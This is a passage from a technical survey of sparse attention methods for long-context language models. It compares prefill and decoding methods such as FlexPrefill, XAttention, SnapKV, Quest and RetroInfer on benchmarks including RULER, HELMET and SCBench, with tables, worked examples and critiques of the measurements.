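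A head that puts most of its weight on an attention sink could reach a 90% target with very few other tokens, so FlexPrefill makes every head attend to at least 1,024 tokens. Without this minimum, the average RULER score of LLaMA-3.1-8B at the same target fell from 88.4 to 84.8.

Lai and colleagues also measured accuracy and speed on the same models and GPU. The next table gives RULER scores, key-value scores from InfiniteBench, and the time for one attention call at 128,000 tokens. FlexPrefill had a 95% target, and StreamingLLM used the first 1,000 tokens and a dilated window of 8,000.

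| Model | Method | RULER | Key-value | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | Full attention | 78.1 | 60.0 | 659 ms |
| | StreamingLLM | 30.8 | 0.0 | 180 ms |
| | MInference | 58.2 | 14.0 | 216 ms |
| | FlexPrefill | 79.1 | 44.0 | 271 ms |
| GLM-4-9B | Full attention | 82.0 | 19.0 | 1,066 ms |
| | StreamingLLM | 34.9 | 6.6 | 180 ms |
| | MInference | 82.9 | 48.6 | 493 ms |
| | FlexPrefill | 83.4 | 55.4 | 409 ms |

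With a 90% target, FlexPrefill took 186 ms on LLaMA-3.1-8B, about as long as StreamingLLM, and scored 77.9 on RULER, compared with StreamingLLM's 30.8. Input-dependent selection can therefore be far more accurate than a fixed pattern in about the same time. Lowering the target to 80% made attention 5.2 times as fast as full attention but reduced the score to 71.4. With a 60% target, attention was 9.8 times as fast as full attention, and the score fell to 62.0.

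On LLaMA-3.1-8B, FlexPrefill matched full attention on RULER but scored 16 points below full attention's 60 on key-value retrieval, so an average over many tasks can hide a loss on the hardest kind of lookup. The key-value scores for GLM-4-9B are hard to believe, because skipping comparisons appears to more than double the number of correct answers. Jiang and colleagues measured 41.0 for full attention on this model, so something in the later test's set-up may have lowered the full-attention score.

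### Scoring every block

Xu and colleagues object that a pattern important to earlier queries may be missing from the last ones. Their method, XAttention, therefore samples the whole attention matrix. It divides the matrix into small squares, usually 8 by 8, and adds up the scores along each square's antidiagonal, which runs from the lower left to the upper right. It uses these sums to score each block, then keeps the highest-scoring blocks for each group of queries until they reach a coverage target.

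An antidiagonal contains one entry from every row and column of the square, so it samples every token. As a line, it also crosses every diagonal, as Xu and colleagues point out, but its individual entries can miss some. In a square with an even side, the query and key of every sampled pair are an odd distance apart, so the samples would miss a diagonal one entry wide at an even distance. The method works well in practice, so real diagonals may often be wider. With 8 by 8 squares, the method averaged 88.5 on RULER, compared with 82.5 for random entries and 81.1 for entries along each square's main diagonal.

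To choose what to attend to, XAttention computes one in eight dot products, which takes a sixteenth of full attention's arithmetic. That is far more than scoring with 64 probes takes, yet Xu and colleagues measured a selection time up to 24.9 times shorter than MInference's, probably because XAttention's scoring is one large matrix multiplication, which GPUs do very efficiently. At 256,000 tokens, attention ran up to 13.5 times as fast as with FlashAttention. XAttention's average RULER score was slightly above full attention's, but at 128,000 tokens it scored 72.3, compared with 76.9 for full attention and 74.7 for FlexPrefill.

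The coverage target applies only to the estimated weights, so the true recall may be lower. *POEM* (2026), a newer method that also uses antidiagonal scores, states the same limitation for its own selection rule.

*RRAttention* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) criticizes XAttention for adding up scores that belong to different queries. RRAttention samples one query from every 8 tokens and compares it with the sum of each group of 8 keys. The sampled position rotates from head to head, so the first head uses the last token of each group, the second uses the one before it, and so on. This needs only one in 64 dot products, but at 128,000 tokens selection took just 18% less time than XAttention's. The last block of queries always keeps full attention.

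Removing the rotation lowered the average score on HELMET, a benchmark of long-context tasks, only from 55.80 to 55.65. Even with rotation, each head skips seven of every eight queries, and another head that samples them may serve a different function.

Selecting whole blocks also means computing many unimportant comparisons. On HELMET's recall tasks, the blocks RRAttention selected contained 93% of the keys that make up 95% of a query's attention weight, but those keys were only 13% of all the keys in the selected blocks.

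SeerAttention learns to score blocks instead of using a hand-written rule. It adds a small gate to each attention layer, and the rest of the model is unchanged. The gate takes averaged queries and the average, maximum and minimum of the keys in each block of 64 tokens. It passes these through learned matrices and multiplies the results. During training, Gao and colleagues run full attention, take the largest attention weight in each block, and train the gate to predict it. A block with one important token therefore gets a high target even if its average weight is low. Training on 500 million tokens took about 40 A100 GPU-hours.

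On LLaMA-3.1-8B, SeerAttention skipped about 85% of the comparisons at 128,000 tokens and made prefill up to 2.43 times as fast. It scored 73.4 on RULER, compared with 76.3 for full attention, but Xu and colleagues measured only 51.6 for it. Gao and colleagues applied sparsity only to the context and gave the question full attention, which could explain part of their higher score. In the TriangleMix experiment, giving only the last tokens full attention recovered about half of the loss.

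### A comparison at equal sparsity

Liu and colleagues compared three of these methods on HELMET at 128,000 tokens, with settings that made each method skip nearly the same share of the attention matrix. HELMET's recall tasks include key-value lookups and retrieval tasks from RULER.

| Model | Method | Skipped | Recall tasks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | Full attention | 0% | 94.8 | 49.7 |
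| | FlexPrefill | 75% | 93.4 | 48.4 |
| | XAttention | 76% | 86.1 | 47.8 |
| | RRAttention | 76% | 92.3 | 48.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Full attention | 0% | 50.3 | 39.6 |
| | FlexPrefill | 72% | 38.6 | 29.7 |
| | XAttention | 71% | 43.1 | 37.0 |
| | RRAttention | 71% | 48.3 | 38.5 |

No method is best in every column, and the choice of model can matter more than the choice of method. FlexPrefill's average score fell slightly on LLaMA-3.1-8B but by a quarter on Qwen2.5-7B. All three methods lost points on the recall tasks with both models. With a stricter target that skipped 66% of the matrix, RRAttention scored 94.75 on the recall tasks with LLaMA-3.1-8B, almost the same as full attention. Liu and colleagues report a 2.4-fold speedup over full attention at this length.

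### Use in Qwen2.5-1M

*Qwen2.5-1M Technical Report* (2025) describes how Alibaba's Qwen team adapted MInference for sparse prefill in Qwen2.5-1M, a family of models that accept up to 1 million tokens. The first change was to read the prompt in chunks of 32,768 tokens, because processing 1 million tokens at once would take 71 GB of memory for the temporary results of a single feed-forward layer in the 7-billion-parameter model. Since the system cannot use the end of the prompt to select columns for an earlier chunk, it uses the last 64 tokens of each chunk.

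The second problem was accuracy. With the original MInference, the 7-billion-parameter model found at most 60% of the needles in some tests beyond 400,000 tokens. With full attention, it found most of them even at 1 million. The offline search had used texts shorter than 32,000 tokens, and its settings were not enough for much longer ones. The team measured each head's recall on texts of 1 million tokens and added columns and diagonals wherever recall was too low.

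Measuring recall takes little compute, because recall is the softmax denominator over the selected tokens divided by the denominator over all tokens, and FlashAttention already computes these totals. In the four-token example from the first section, selecting tokens 2 and 4 gives a recall of 27.48 / 31.19, or 0.88. The team also corrected a conflict with the model's method for handling very long texts, which breaks up the diagonals by renumbering distances between tokens.

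After both corrections, the model recovered most of its accuracy, and prefill was still about four times as fast as with full attention. The speedup also depends on the GPU program that computes attention. At 1 million tokens and with the same selection settings, MInference's own program ran attention 13.7 times as fast as FlashAttention, and Alibaba's ran it 27.8 times as fast.

### When the last tokens are a poor guide

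Columns and diagonals work only if the probes attend to the same tokens as the rest of the prompt, or if what the other tokens attend to matters little for the answer. Lai and colleagues tested this by taking FlexPrefill's probes for columns and diagonals from the middle of the prompt instead of the end. LLaMA-3.1-8B's RULER score fell from 94.7 to 38.5 at 16,000 tokens, and from 79.1 to 10.6 at 128,000.

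They conclude that the last queries are the right choice. But queries in the middle can't attend to later keys, so the test also prevents the model from selecting any column in the second half of the prompt. If that were the only problem, the model should keep roughly half its score, since it could still retrieve from the first half. The much larger drop at 128,000 tokens suggests that the probes also need to contain the question, which in these tests comes at the end.

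Real prompts don't always end with the question. A user might ask it before pasting in a long document, or follow it with a paragraph of formatting instructions. MInference's 64 probe tokens cover only about 40 to 50 English words, so such a paragraph could take up all of them. The last tokens might still carry some information about the question, because they can attend to it, but these experiments don't test that. A follow-up question about the same prompt raises a similar problem, because the model selected the columns for the first question.

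Chunked reading makes the assumption harder to satisfy. When Qwen2.5-1M processes the first chunk of a long document, it uses the chunk's last 64 tokens as probes, while a question at the end of the prompt is still hundreds of thousands of tokens away. When it processes the final chunk, it can use the question to select columns anywhere in the document, but it computed the keys and values for earlier chunks without seeing the question. A model with full attention also processes the document before the question, but it doesn't discard comparisons based on those 64 tokens.

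XAttention and SeerAttention avoid the assumption because they select blocks of keys separately for each block of queries. They can therefore find the tokens relevant to a question wherever the question appears in the prompt, but only if the block scores identify the blocks that contain those tokens.

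## How can a model choose while generating, and what is lost when the cache is cut?

The methods in the previous section speed up prompt processing. Once the model starts to write its answer, memory traffic becomes the bottleneck. A method can reduce this traffic by deleting entries from the KV cache, which also saves memory but can't be undone. Or it can keep the whole cache and read only part of it at each step. The selection can then change with each new query, but the method needs a quick way to find the right entries.

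### Deleting entries

StreamingLLM deletes entries by position. The method in *H2O* (2023), short for Heavy-Hitter Oracle, deletes them according to how much attention they have received so far. Each head does the following:

1. Whenever a new token attends to the cache, the head adds the resulting weights to a running total for each entry.
2. If the cache is over its budget, the head sets aside the most recent entries, which are safe from deletion.
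3. It deletes the entry with the lowest total among the rest.

These totals favour old tokens because more queries have attended to them. If every query spread its attention evenly, token $j$ in a text of $n$ tokens would receive a total of about $\ln(n/j)$. In a text of 125,000 tokens, that is 4.8 for token 1,000 and 0.7 for a token in the middle, although neither is more relevant. A question at the end of the prompt adds only a few dozen queries, so it has little influence on which entries stay in the cache.

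*SnapKV* (2024) avoids this problem by looking only at the end of the prompt, where the question usually is. It deletes once, between prefill and decoding. The numbers below are the settings that Li and colleagues used in their tests:

1. The model processes the prompt with full attention.
2. Each head adds up the attention that the last 32 tokens, the observation window, pay to every earlier token.
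3. It replaces each total with the average over five neighbouring tokens, so that a token with a high total also helps its neighbours to survive.
4. It keeps the entries with the highest totals and the observation window itself, 4,096 entries in all, and deletes the rest.

For LLaMA-3-8B and a prompt of 131,072 tokens, this cuts the cache from 16 GiB to 512 MiB.

Jiang and colleagues tested SnapKV on InfiniteBench, using LLaMA-3-8B with full attention during prefill. The model still found every passkey and every number, but its score on key-value retrieval fell from 14.4 to 1.8, or from 72 correct answers to 9. Its average over all ten tasks fell only from 38.2 to 36.0.

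SnapKV loses the answer even when the observation window contains the question. A likely reason is that the window shows only where the answer begins. In the induction mechanism, the last token of the prompt attends to the first token of the right value. The model computes the query for the second token only after it has written the first, and by then SnapKV has made its deletions. Averaging over five tokens protects about two tokens on either side of a token with a high total, which is enough for a two-token passkey and nearly enough for a four-token number, but far too little for a 23-token value.

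Results from Liu and colleagues fit this explanation. When SnapKV kept about 2,000 entries, Yi-9B found 100% of the passkeys, 63% of the numbers and 0.5% of the values. Answer length may not be the only cause, because the tests also differ in how many similar distractors they contain. Liu and colleagues' finding from the third section, that the most important tokens change during an answer, also fits the explanation. *RetroInfer* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looked at a single head at steps 1, 20 and 40 of an answer and found that its 100 most important tokens overlapped by only 31%.

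### Quest: reading a few pages

*Quest* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) keeps every cache entry and selects which ones to read for each new query. It divides the cache into pages of neighbouring tokens, usually 16 per page. For each page it stores two extra vectors, the minimum and maximum of each coordinate over the page's keys. From these it can calculate an upper bound on the query's dot product with any key in the page.

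Let $m_c$ and $M_c$ be the minimum and maximum of coordinate $c$. Every key in the page has a value $k_c$ between them. If the query's coordinate $q_c$ is positive, the product $q_c k_c$ is at most $q_c M_c$. If $q_c$ is negative, it is at most $q_c m_c$. Taking the larger product for each coordinate and adding them up gives

$$q\cdot k\;\le\;\sum_{c=1}^{d}\max(q_c m_c,\;q_c M_c).$$

Here is the calculation for the query (2, −1) and two pages with two keys each:

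| | Page A | Page B |
|---|---|---|
| Keys | (3, 4) and (−1, −2) | (2, 0) and (1, −1) |
| Minimum | (−1, −2) | (1, −1) |
| Maximum | (3, 4) | (2, 0) |
| Upper bound | 6 + 2 = 8 | 4 + 1 = 5 |
| Actual dot products | 2 and 0 | 4 and 3 |

If Quest can read only one page, it picks page A, although both keys in page B match the query better. The bound for page A combines the first coordinate of one key with the second coordinate of the other, and no key in the page has both. Real keys have 128 coordinates, so many more such combinations are possible.

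To score a page of 16 tokens, Quest reads two summary vectors instead of the page's 32 vectors, so scoring every page takes about 6% of the memory traffic of reading the full cache. With a budget of 4,096 tokens out of 131,072, it then reads another 3%, which brings the total to less than a tenth of the original traffic. Tang and colleagues measured attention up to 7 times as fast as full attention, and a total latency up to 2.2 times lower. Quest doesn't save any memory, because the whole cache stays on the GPU along with the summary vectors.

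It also does no better than SnapKV at key-value retrieval. With a budget of about 2,000 tokens, Liu and colleagues measured a score of 0.0 on all three models they tested, although LLaMA-3-8B still found every passkey and number. They attribute this to inaccurate page summaries. An average InfiniteBench list fills about 7,600 pages of 16 tokens, but the budget covers only 128. The right page has to rank among those 128 in each head that matters and for each of the 23 tokens, and all the other pages contain the same kind of random strings.

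### Searching the cache

If the cache is too large for the GPU, a program can move most of it to the CPU's memory, which is cheap and plentiful but has a slow connection to the GPU. The A100 server in the RetroInfer tests transfers 32 GB per second over this connection, about a sixtieth of the speed of the GPU's own memory. Moving a 16 GiB cache to the GPU would take about half a second for every token, so the program has to find the important entries without moving the rest.

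*InfLLM* (2024) adds such a store, called a context memory, to a sliding window so that models trained on a few thousand tokens can process much longer texts. The method divides older tokens into blocks and picks a few representative keys from each. At each step, it compares the query with these representatives and loads the blocks that match best. It has a weakness similar to that of Quest's summaries, because a token unlike any of its block's representatives is hard to find.

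RetrievalAttention, the method of Liu and colleagues, searches for individual keys. The GPU keeps the first 128 tokens and the most recent 512. The CPU stores the rest in an index, a data structure for finding the stored vectors closest to a query without comparing the query with every vector. For each new query, the CPU retrieves the 100 best keys and computes attention over them, while the GPU computes attention over its own 640 tokens. The program then combines the totals from both, as FlashAttention does with its tiles.

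Search engines have used such indexes for years, but standard ones work badly for attention. They group vectors that lie close together, on the assumption that the best matches for a query will also be close to each other. This assumption holds when queries and stored vectors come from the same distribution. In attention, different learned matrices produce the queries and the keys, and the researchers found that queries lay more than ten times as far from the keys as the keys lay from one another.

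Suppose the keys are (−10, 1), (−9, 0), (9, 0) and (10, 1), and the query is (0, 5). The dot products are 5, 0, 0 and 5, so the first and last keys match best, even though they are the farthest apart. An index that groups neighbours puts the first two keys in one cluster and the last two in another. Both clusters have an average score of 2.5, so the search has to read both. On real vectors, a common cluster index had to scan 30% to 50% of the keys to find at least 95 of the best 100. Searching with keys in place of queries required scanning only 1% to 5%.

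Their solution is to build the index using the prompt's queries. During prefill, the GPU runs an exact search for the keys that best match each query. The program then links keys that matched the same query and discards the queries. In the example, an earlier query of (0, 4) would have linked (−10, 1) directly to (10, 1), so a search that reaches one also finds the other. With these links, a search needs to scan only 1% to 3% of the keys. The method relies on the queries during the answer resembling those in the prompt.

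The next table shows results for LLaMA-3-8B. All the sparse methods found every passkey and number. The timings are for 128,000 tokens on an RTX 4090, a consumer GPU with 24 GB of memory.

| Method | Key-value | RULER, 128,000 tokens | Seconds per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 17.5 | 78.7 | out of memory |
| SnapKV | 0.5 | 58.7 | 0.028 |
| InfLLM | 0.5 | 25.7 | 0.069 |
| Exact search, 100 keys | 8.5 | 74.3 | 0.922 |
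| RetrievalAttention, 100 keys | 9.0 | 74.7 | 0.188 |
| Exact search, 2,000 keys | 14.5 | – | – |
| RetrievalAttention, 2,000 keys | 14.0 | – | – |

RetrievalAttention loses almost no accuracy by using an index, since it scores about the same as an exact search through all the keys. The number of keys retrieved has a much larger effect. With only 100 keys, even an exact search loses half of the correct answers, while with 2,000 it recovers most of them. But RetrievalAttention is slower than SnapKV, taking nearly seven times as long per token at a context length of 128,000 tokens.

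### Estimating what the search leaves out

RetroInfer also keeps most of the cache in CPU memory, but it sends the selected entries to the GPU and computes attention there. It groups similar keys into clusters of 16 on average. To save time it forms clusters only within segments of 8,192 tokens, which gives nearly the same quality as clustering the whole text. For each cluster, the GPU stores the average key, the sum of the values and the number of tokens. It then treats the text in three parts:

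1. It always attends to the first 4 tokens and the 64 most recent ones.
2. It ranks the clusters by the dot product of the query with their average key and attends exactly to the tokens in the best 1.8%.
3. For the next 23% of clusters, it estimates the contribution from the stored averages and sums, without fetching any tokens.

For a cluster of $s$ tokens with average key $\bar k$ and value sum $V$, the estimate adds $s\,e^{q\cdot\bar k/\sqrt d}$ to the softmax denominator and $e^{q\cdot\bar k/\sqrt d}\,V$ to the numerator. If tokens 1 and 2 from the worked example in the first section formed a cluster, their scaled scores of 1 and 3 would average 2. The denominator estimate would be 2 × 7.39, or 14.8, but the true sum is 22.8. This estimate is never too high, because the exponential of an average is at most the average of the exponentials. It is accurate when the scores in a cluster are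 similar. For scores of 1.9 and 2.1, the estimate is 14.8 and the true sum is 14.9.

This estimate improved accuracy by up to 20% on individual RULER tasks. Chen and colleagues report that, across four models, RetroInfer scored only 0.7 to 2 points below full attention on RULER at 128,000 tokens. It also found every needle in texts of up to 1 million tokens. They didn't test it on InfiniteBench's key-value task, on which most other decoding methods fail.

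The speedup comes mainly from using less GPU memory. The averages and value sums take up about 6% as much space as the cache, and the GPU holds another 5% of the entries in a buffer of recently used blocks. With full attention, an A100 running LLaMA-3-8B can serve only four conversations of 128,000 tokens at once. RetroInfer can serve many more, and at 120,000 tokens it generated up to 4.4 times as many tokens per second across all conversations as full attention did. For one or two conversations, full attention was about as fast or slightly faster.

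Between 79% and 94% of the entries that RetroInfer needs are already in the buffer. This is consistent with the overlap of only 31%, because that overlap was measured between steps 20 apart, and RetroInfer updates the buffer as the model generates the answer. A missing entry does much less harm than in SnapKV, because RetroInfer can fetch it from CPU memory.

### Reusing a choice in later layers

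Deshmukh, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found in *Kascade* that neighbouring layers tend to attend to the same tokens. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, the most important tokens in layer 16 captured 99% of the attention weight that layers 17 and 18 gave to their own most important tokens. Kascade therefore computes all the scores in five of the model's 32 layers, the anchor layers, and selects the top 10% of tokens there. Each layer in between reuses the selection from the anchor layer before it, so Kascade doesn't need an approximate search.

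Kascade searches for the anchor layers once, using a set of sample questions, and picks those that maximize the similarity between each anchor and the layers that depend on it. Heads with the same number in different layers may do different things, so Kascade also matches each head to the most similar head in the anchor layer.

At 131,072 tokens on an H100, Kascade's decoding attention ran 4.1 times as fast as FlashAttention-3. The anchor layers limit the gain because they take about as long as they would with full attention. Even if the other layers took no time, the speedup would be only 6.5 times. Kascade also keeps the whole cache on the GPU, so it saves no memory.

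Deshmukh and colleagues tested it on AIME-24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems whose solutions run to more than 10,000 tokens. Each sparse method could attend to 10% of the tokens, except StreamingLLM, which had a window of 30%.

| Method | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 50.4 | 73.8 |
| Kascade | 47.9 | 70.4 |
| Quest | 7.5 | 25.3 |
| StreamingLLM | 0.0 | 0.0 |

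Kascade came close to full attention, but its answers were 29% longer on the first model and 10% longer on the second, which offsets part of the speedup. On LongBench, Quest was only 1.5 points below full attention with LLaMA-3.1-8B. Most LongBench answers are short, so Quest has fewer steps in which to make errors.

Errors can build up over a long answer because the attention output at one step feeds into the keys and values that later steps read. *Retrospective Sparse Attention for Efficient Long-Context Generation*, by Choi, Kang and colleagues, describes a method for correcting these errors afterwards. When a later step loads cache entries that an earlier query missed, the method also uses them to correct the earlier output. The paper reports accuracy gains of up to 21.9% over other methods on long answers.

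### A second question about the same text

A user often asks several questions about one document. Most of the tests so far pose only one, which favours methods that select entries with that question in view. Li and colleagues built SCBench to measure what happens afterwards. It has 931 sessions with 4,853 questions, and the inputs average 227,000 tokens. Its 12 tasks fall into four groups:

- **Exact retrieval:** the three tasks from the Tri-shape comparison, including key-value retrieval.
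- **Retrieval by meaning:** finding a function in a code repository from a description, and answering English, Chinese and multiple-choice questions about long texts.
- **Use of the whole text:** learning a task from many examples, summarizing papers, and finding values such as the maximum or median of a long array.
- **Mixed tasks:** alternating between summaries and needles, or between functions and key-value pairs.

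SCBench reuses the text in two ways. In multi-turn mode, the questions follow one another in a conversation, with the correct answer inserted after each. In multi-request mode, the model first processes the text without a question and stores the cache, and every question starts from that stored copy, as when several people ask about the same document. In this mode, SnapKV has to select what to delete from the cache before any question arrives.

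The table shows average scores for LLaMA-3.1-8B. The sparse methods had a budget of 1/32, and MInference was sparse only during prefill.

| Method | Keeps the whole cache | Exact retrieval, multi-turn | All tasks, multi-turn | Exact retrieval, multi-request | All tasks, multi-request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | Yes | 57.1 | 48.7 | 29.5 | 37.2 |
| MInference | Yes | 39.1 | 42.5 | 28.9 | 36.4 |
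| RetrievalAttention | Yes | 25.0 | 29.4 | 17.9 | 25.8 |
| Quest | Yes | 8.2 | 22.1 | 6.7 | 19.6 |
| SnapKV | No | 6.1 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 15.2 |
| StreamingLLM | No | 0.4 | 15.5 | 0.0 | 14.5 |

The two methods that delete entries have the lowest scores in both modes. But Quest is barely ahead of SnapKV in conversations, so keeping every entry helps only if the method can find the right ones. RetrievalAttention may do better than these scores, because SCBench tested it with a standard cluster index instead of the one built from the prompt's queries.

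Not having the question hurts SnapKV most clearly on GLM-4-9B. Its exact-retrieval score was 18.1 in conversations and 0.9 in multi-request mode, while full attention went only from 48.9 to 44.8. (SCBench's detailed results give lower scores for SnapKV in conversations than its averages do, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain.)

Li and colleagues conclude that methods with a reduced cache do well on the first question and fail on later ones. Their results for individual questions support this only in part. These are the key-value scores for LLaMA-3.1-8B in a conversation:

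| Method | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 | Question 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 62 | 59 | 68 | 66 | 70 |
| MInference | 31 | 35 | 46 | 56 | 50 |
| SnapKV | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| StreamingLLM | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

SnapKV already fails on the first question, so its score has little room to fall on later ones. On summaries its score does fall, from 36.2 on the first question to an average of 29.3 on the other four. But full attention also drops, from 44.2 to 39.5, so SnapKV's deficit grows by only about 2 points. The multi-request scores are better evidence that deletion makes a cache hard to reuse.

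The inserted correct answers may also have helped raise MInference's scores, because they serve as examples for the next question. With the model's own answers inserted instead, MInference fell from 34.5 on the first question to 25.4 on the fifth, StreamingLLM from 14.8 to 5.6, and full attention from 32.4 to 29.8.

### Why a deleted entry may matter later

Suppose the first question about the miniature list from the third section asks for the value of b7d0. The model needs 13f8, and nothing in the question makes 77d2 look important. A method that deletes 77d2 can still answer correctly, but if the next question asks for the value of 08c9, the answer is no longer in the cache. Attention during the first question can't help predict which value the next one will need, because the pairs are random and the questions are unrelated.

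With a budget of 4,096 entries and about 50 tokens per pair, a head can keep only about 80 of SCBench's 2,500 pairs, or 3%, however the pairs are chosen. Li and colleagues visualized the attention in this task and found that the important entries stayed much the same during one answer but changed from question to question. A new question can send attention to any part of the list. The RetrievalAttention measurements show that the important tokens also change within an answer, though probably often because attention is moving along the same value.

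Deleting cache entries matters for chats and for agents, which are programs that let a model work through a task in many steps. Model providers such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reuse the cache when several requests begin with the same text, so they don't have to process that text again. A coding agent might load a repository once, look up one function to understand a bug, and need a different function 20 steps later. If the system has deleted the second function's entries, it has to process the repository again or continue without them.

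One option is to keep the full cache in CPU memory and copy a smaller selection to the GPU for each question. SnapKV could then select again whenever a new question arrives, since it needs only the last few queries and the stored keys. This would save GPU memory but not total memory, and it would help only with later questions. Partway through an answer, the model could still lose the end of a long identifier unless it also selected again at each step, as RetrievalAttention and RetroInfer do.

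## How much attention can be skipped, and on which tasks?

SnapKV eliminated most of a model's correct answers on key-value retrieval but only slightly lowered its average score across InfiniteBench's ten tasks. Any estimate of how much attention a model can skip depends on the tests used, because some common tests barely require distant text.

### What the common tests measure

The last column of this table gives the expected result for a model that attends only to the first few tokens and a window of recent tokens in every layer.

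| Test | What the model has to do | Could a fixed window pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Predict each next token | Yes, nearly |
| Single needle | Return a number from one odd sentence | Only if the sentence is in view |
| RULER, multi-key | Find one needle among others of the same form | Only if the right one is in view |
| RULER, variable tracing | List all variables that share a value | Only if the whole chain is in view |
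| RULER, common words | Name the ten most common words in a list | No |
| RULER, frequent words | Name the top three words in a very uneven list | Often |
| HELMET | Seven kinds of task | In part |
| MRCR | Reproduce, say, the sixth of several similar texts | Only if all of them are in view |

Llama 2 can process only 4,096 tokens, but its perplexity was about as good as that of models built for much longer texts, according to *Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?* (2024). LongPPL, a later variant of perplexity, counts only the tokens whose prediction depends on distant text. Its scores do track performance on long-context tasks, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025).

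A single needle in ordinary text stands out, so even a crude selection method can find it. Most current models score above 98% on this test, according to the *Sabiá-4 Technical Report* (2026), and a perfect score is weak evidence that a model can handle harder retrieval. *Recursive Sparse Attention* (2026) gives RULER scores at 131,000 tokens for InfLLM, the sliding window with a searchable store. InfLLM found every needle in the easiest of the three single-needle tasks, 7% in the second and none in the third. Its average over all 13 tasks was 29.3, compared with 80.0 for full attention.

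*RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024) makes the needle test harder by adding other needles of the same form. In the hardest multi-key setting, the text consists entirely of needles, which makes the task much like key-value retrieval. In variable tracing, lines such as "X1 = 12345", "X2 = X1" and "X3 = X2" lie far apart in filler text, and the model has to list every variable that equals 12345. If it misses one line, it can also miss all the later variables in the chain.

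The two word-counting tasks look alike but need very different amounts of text. In one version of the common-words task, ten words appear 30 times each and all others appear 3 times. A window covering 4% of the list would contain each of the ten about once, along with hundreds of rarer words that also appear once. In the frequent-words task, the frequency of the $k$-th most common word is proportional to $1/k^2$, and the most common is a filler symbol. The model has to name the next three, which make up about 15%, 7% and 4% of the list. The fifth makes up 2.4%. In a stretch of 1,000 words, the fourth most common word would appear about 38 times and the fifth about 24 times, so a short window is usually enough.

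Scores in *HySparse* (2026) fit this difference. At 16,000 tokens, an 80-billion-parameter hybrid with mostly window layers scored 13.3 on common words, compared with 74.5 for full attention. On frequent words, the hybrid scored 69.2 and full attention scored 80.4.

*HELMET* (Yen, Gao and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark built around applications. Besides synthetic recall, it covers answering from retrieved passages, answering with citations, re-ranking passages, learning from many examples, answering questions about long documents, and summarizing. Window attention might do passably at learning from examples, since the window still holds many of them. Finding the right passage among those retrieved is harder, and for most questions the wrong passages are search results that resemble the right one. Across the 59 models tested, needle tests didn't reliably predict the other results, and scores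 in different categories correlated only weakly.

Sparse attention also affects these categories unevenly. In the HELMET tests that Liu and colleagues ran for RRAttention, FlexPrefill skipped 55% of comparisons on 8,000-token texts. The score for long-document questions rose from 27.2 to 28.4, while the re-ranking score fell from 65.8 to 54.3 and the citation score fell from 32.9 to 23.4.

MRCR, the multi-round coreference test, uses a long conversation in which a user repeatedly makes the same request, such as asking for a riddle about cars. At the end, the model has to reproduce the sixth riddle, so it must find several matching passages and know their order. Mai and Attia explain in *HELM Long Context* (2025) that OpenAI's version also requires a random prefix and scores the answer by its similarity to the right text. A model that returns the wrong riddle can therefore earn some points.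 In their tests, with inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, the best model scored 0.256 out of 1.

### Scope and dispersion

*Is It Really Long Context if All You Need Is Retrieval?* (Goldman, Jacovi and colleagues, 2024) proposes two measures of difficulty besides length: scope, which is how much information a task requires, and dispersion, which is how hard that information is to find. Dispersion rises when the wording obscures the information, irrelevant text separates its parts, or the text states it only once.

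They illustrate this with the Wikipedia article on New York City. A question about the city's population has low scope and low dispersion, because one easily found number answers it. Counting the syllables in the article has high scope but low dispersion. Asking whether the mayor's election came before or after Hurricane Sandy has higher dispersion, because the answer needs two separate passages. Explaining what makes the city prominent in the world is high in both.

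Nawrot and colleagues used these measures to choose the tasks for *The Sparse Frontier*, which they revised in January 2026. They tested six training-free methods:

- **For prefill:** MInference's vertical-slash and block-sparse patterns, and FlexPrefill.
- **For decoding:** SnapKV, Quest, and Ada-SnapKV, which divides SnapKV's budget unevenly among heads.

The researchers tested Qwen2.5 (7 to 72 billion parameters), Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion) and Gemma 3 (4 to 27 billion) on texts of 16,000 to 128,000 tokens. At 128,000 tokens they tested only vertical-slash and Quest, and left out Gemma, which scored close to zero at that length. They ran 7,065 combinations of settings in all.

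Three of the nine tasks are questions about one document among many, and three come from RULER. The other three use generated stories in which a character travels, meets people and trades objects. In Story Retrieval, the model must answer 16 questions about particular chapters. In Story Filtering, it must find the three chapters without a purchase. In Story Multi-hop, it must name the object the character acquired just before a given one.

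| Tasks | Scope | Dispersion | Where scores fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One question about one document (SQuAD, QuALITY, TOEFL) | Low | Low | Little loss even at 95% sparsity |
| Several questions at once (RULER needles, Story Retrieval) | Low | Low | Substantial loss at 80% to 90% |
| RULER common words, Story Filtering | High | Low | From 50% to 67% with some methods |
| RULER variable tracing, Story Multi-hop | Low | High | From 50% to 67% with some methods |

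The first two groups have the same ratings for scope and dispersion but very different tolerance, so other factors must also matter. One is the number of facts. A method that selects columns for the whole prompt, or deletes entries before the answer, has to fit the evidence for all 16 story questions into one budget. Another is how similar the wrong answers are. The version of RULER's needle task used here is a form of key-value retrieval, with four keys to look up in a list of random pairs. None of the nine tasks is high in both scope and dispersion, the combination Goldman and colleagues consider hardest.

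The best method also depended on the task. During prefill, vertical-slash did well at retrieval, while block-sparse attention did better on tasks such as variable tracing and Story Filtering, probably because it selects separately for each block of queries. Quest was the best decoding method overall and tolerated more sparsity than the prefill methods. It did better than Ada-SnapKV on Story Retrieval but worse on RULER's random strings, which fits Quest's score of zero on InfiniteBench's key-value task.

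Larger models did not always tolerate sparsity better. On two easy retrieval tasks at 95% sparsity, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's score fell by 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the 7-billion-parameter model's fell by 0.50. On two hard tasks, the larger model's score fell by 0.21 and the smaller one's by 0.03, partly because the smaller model's score was already low.

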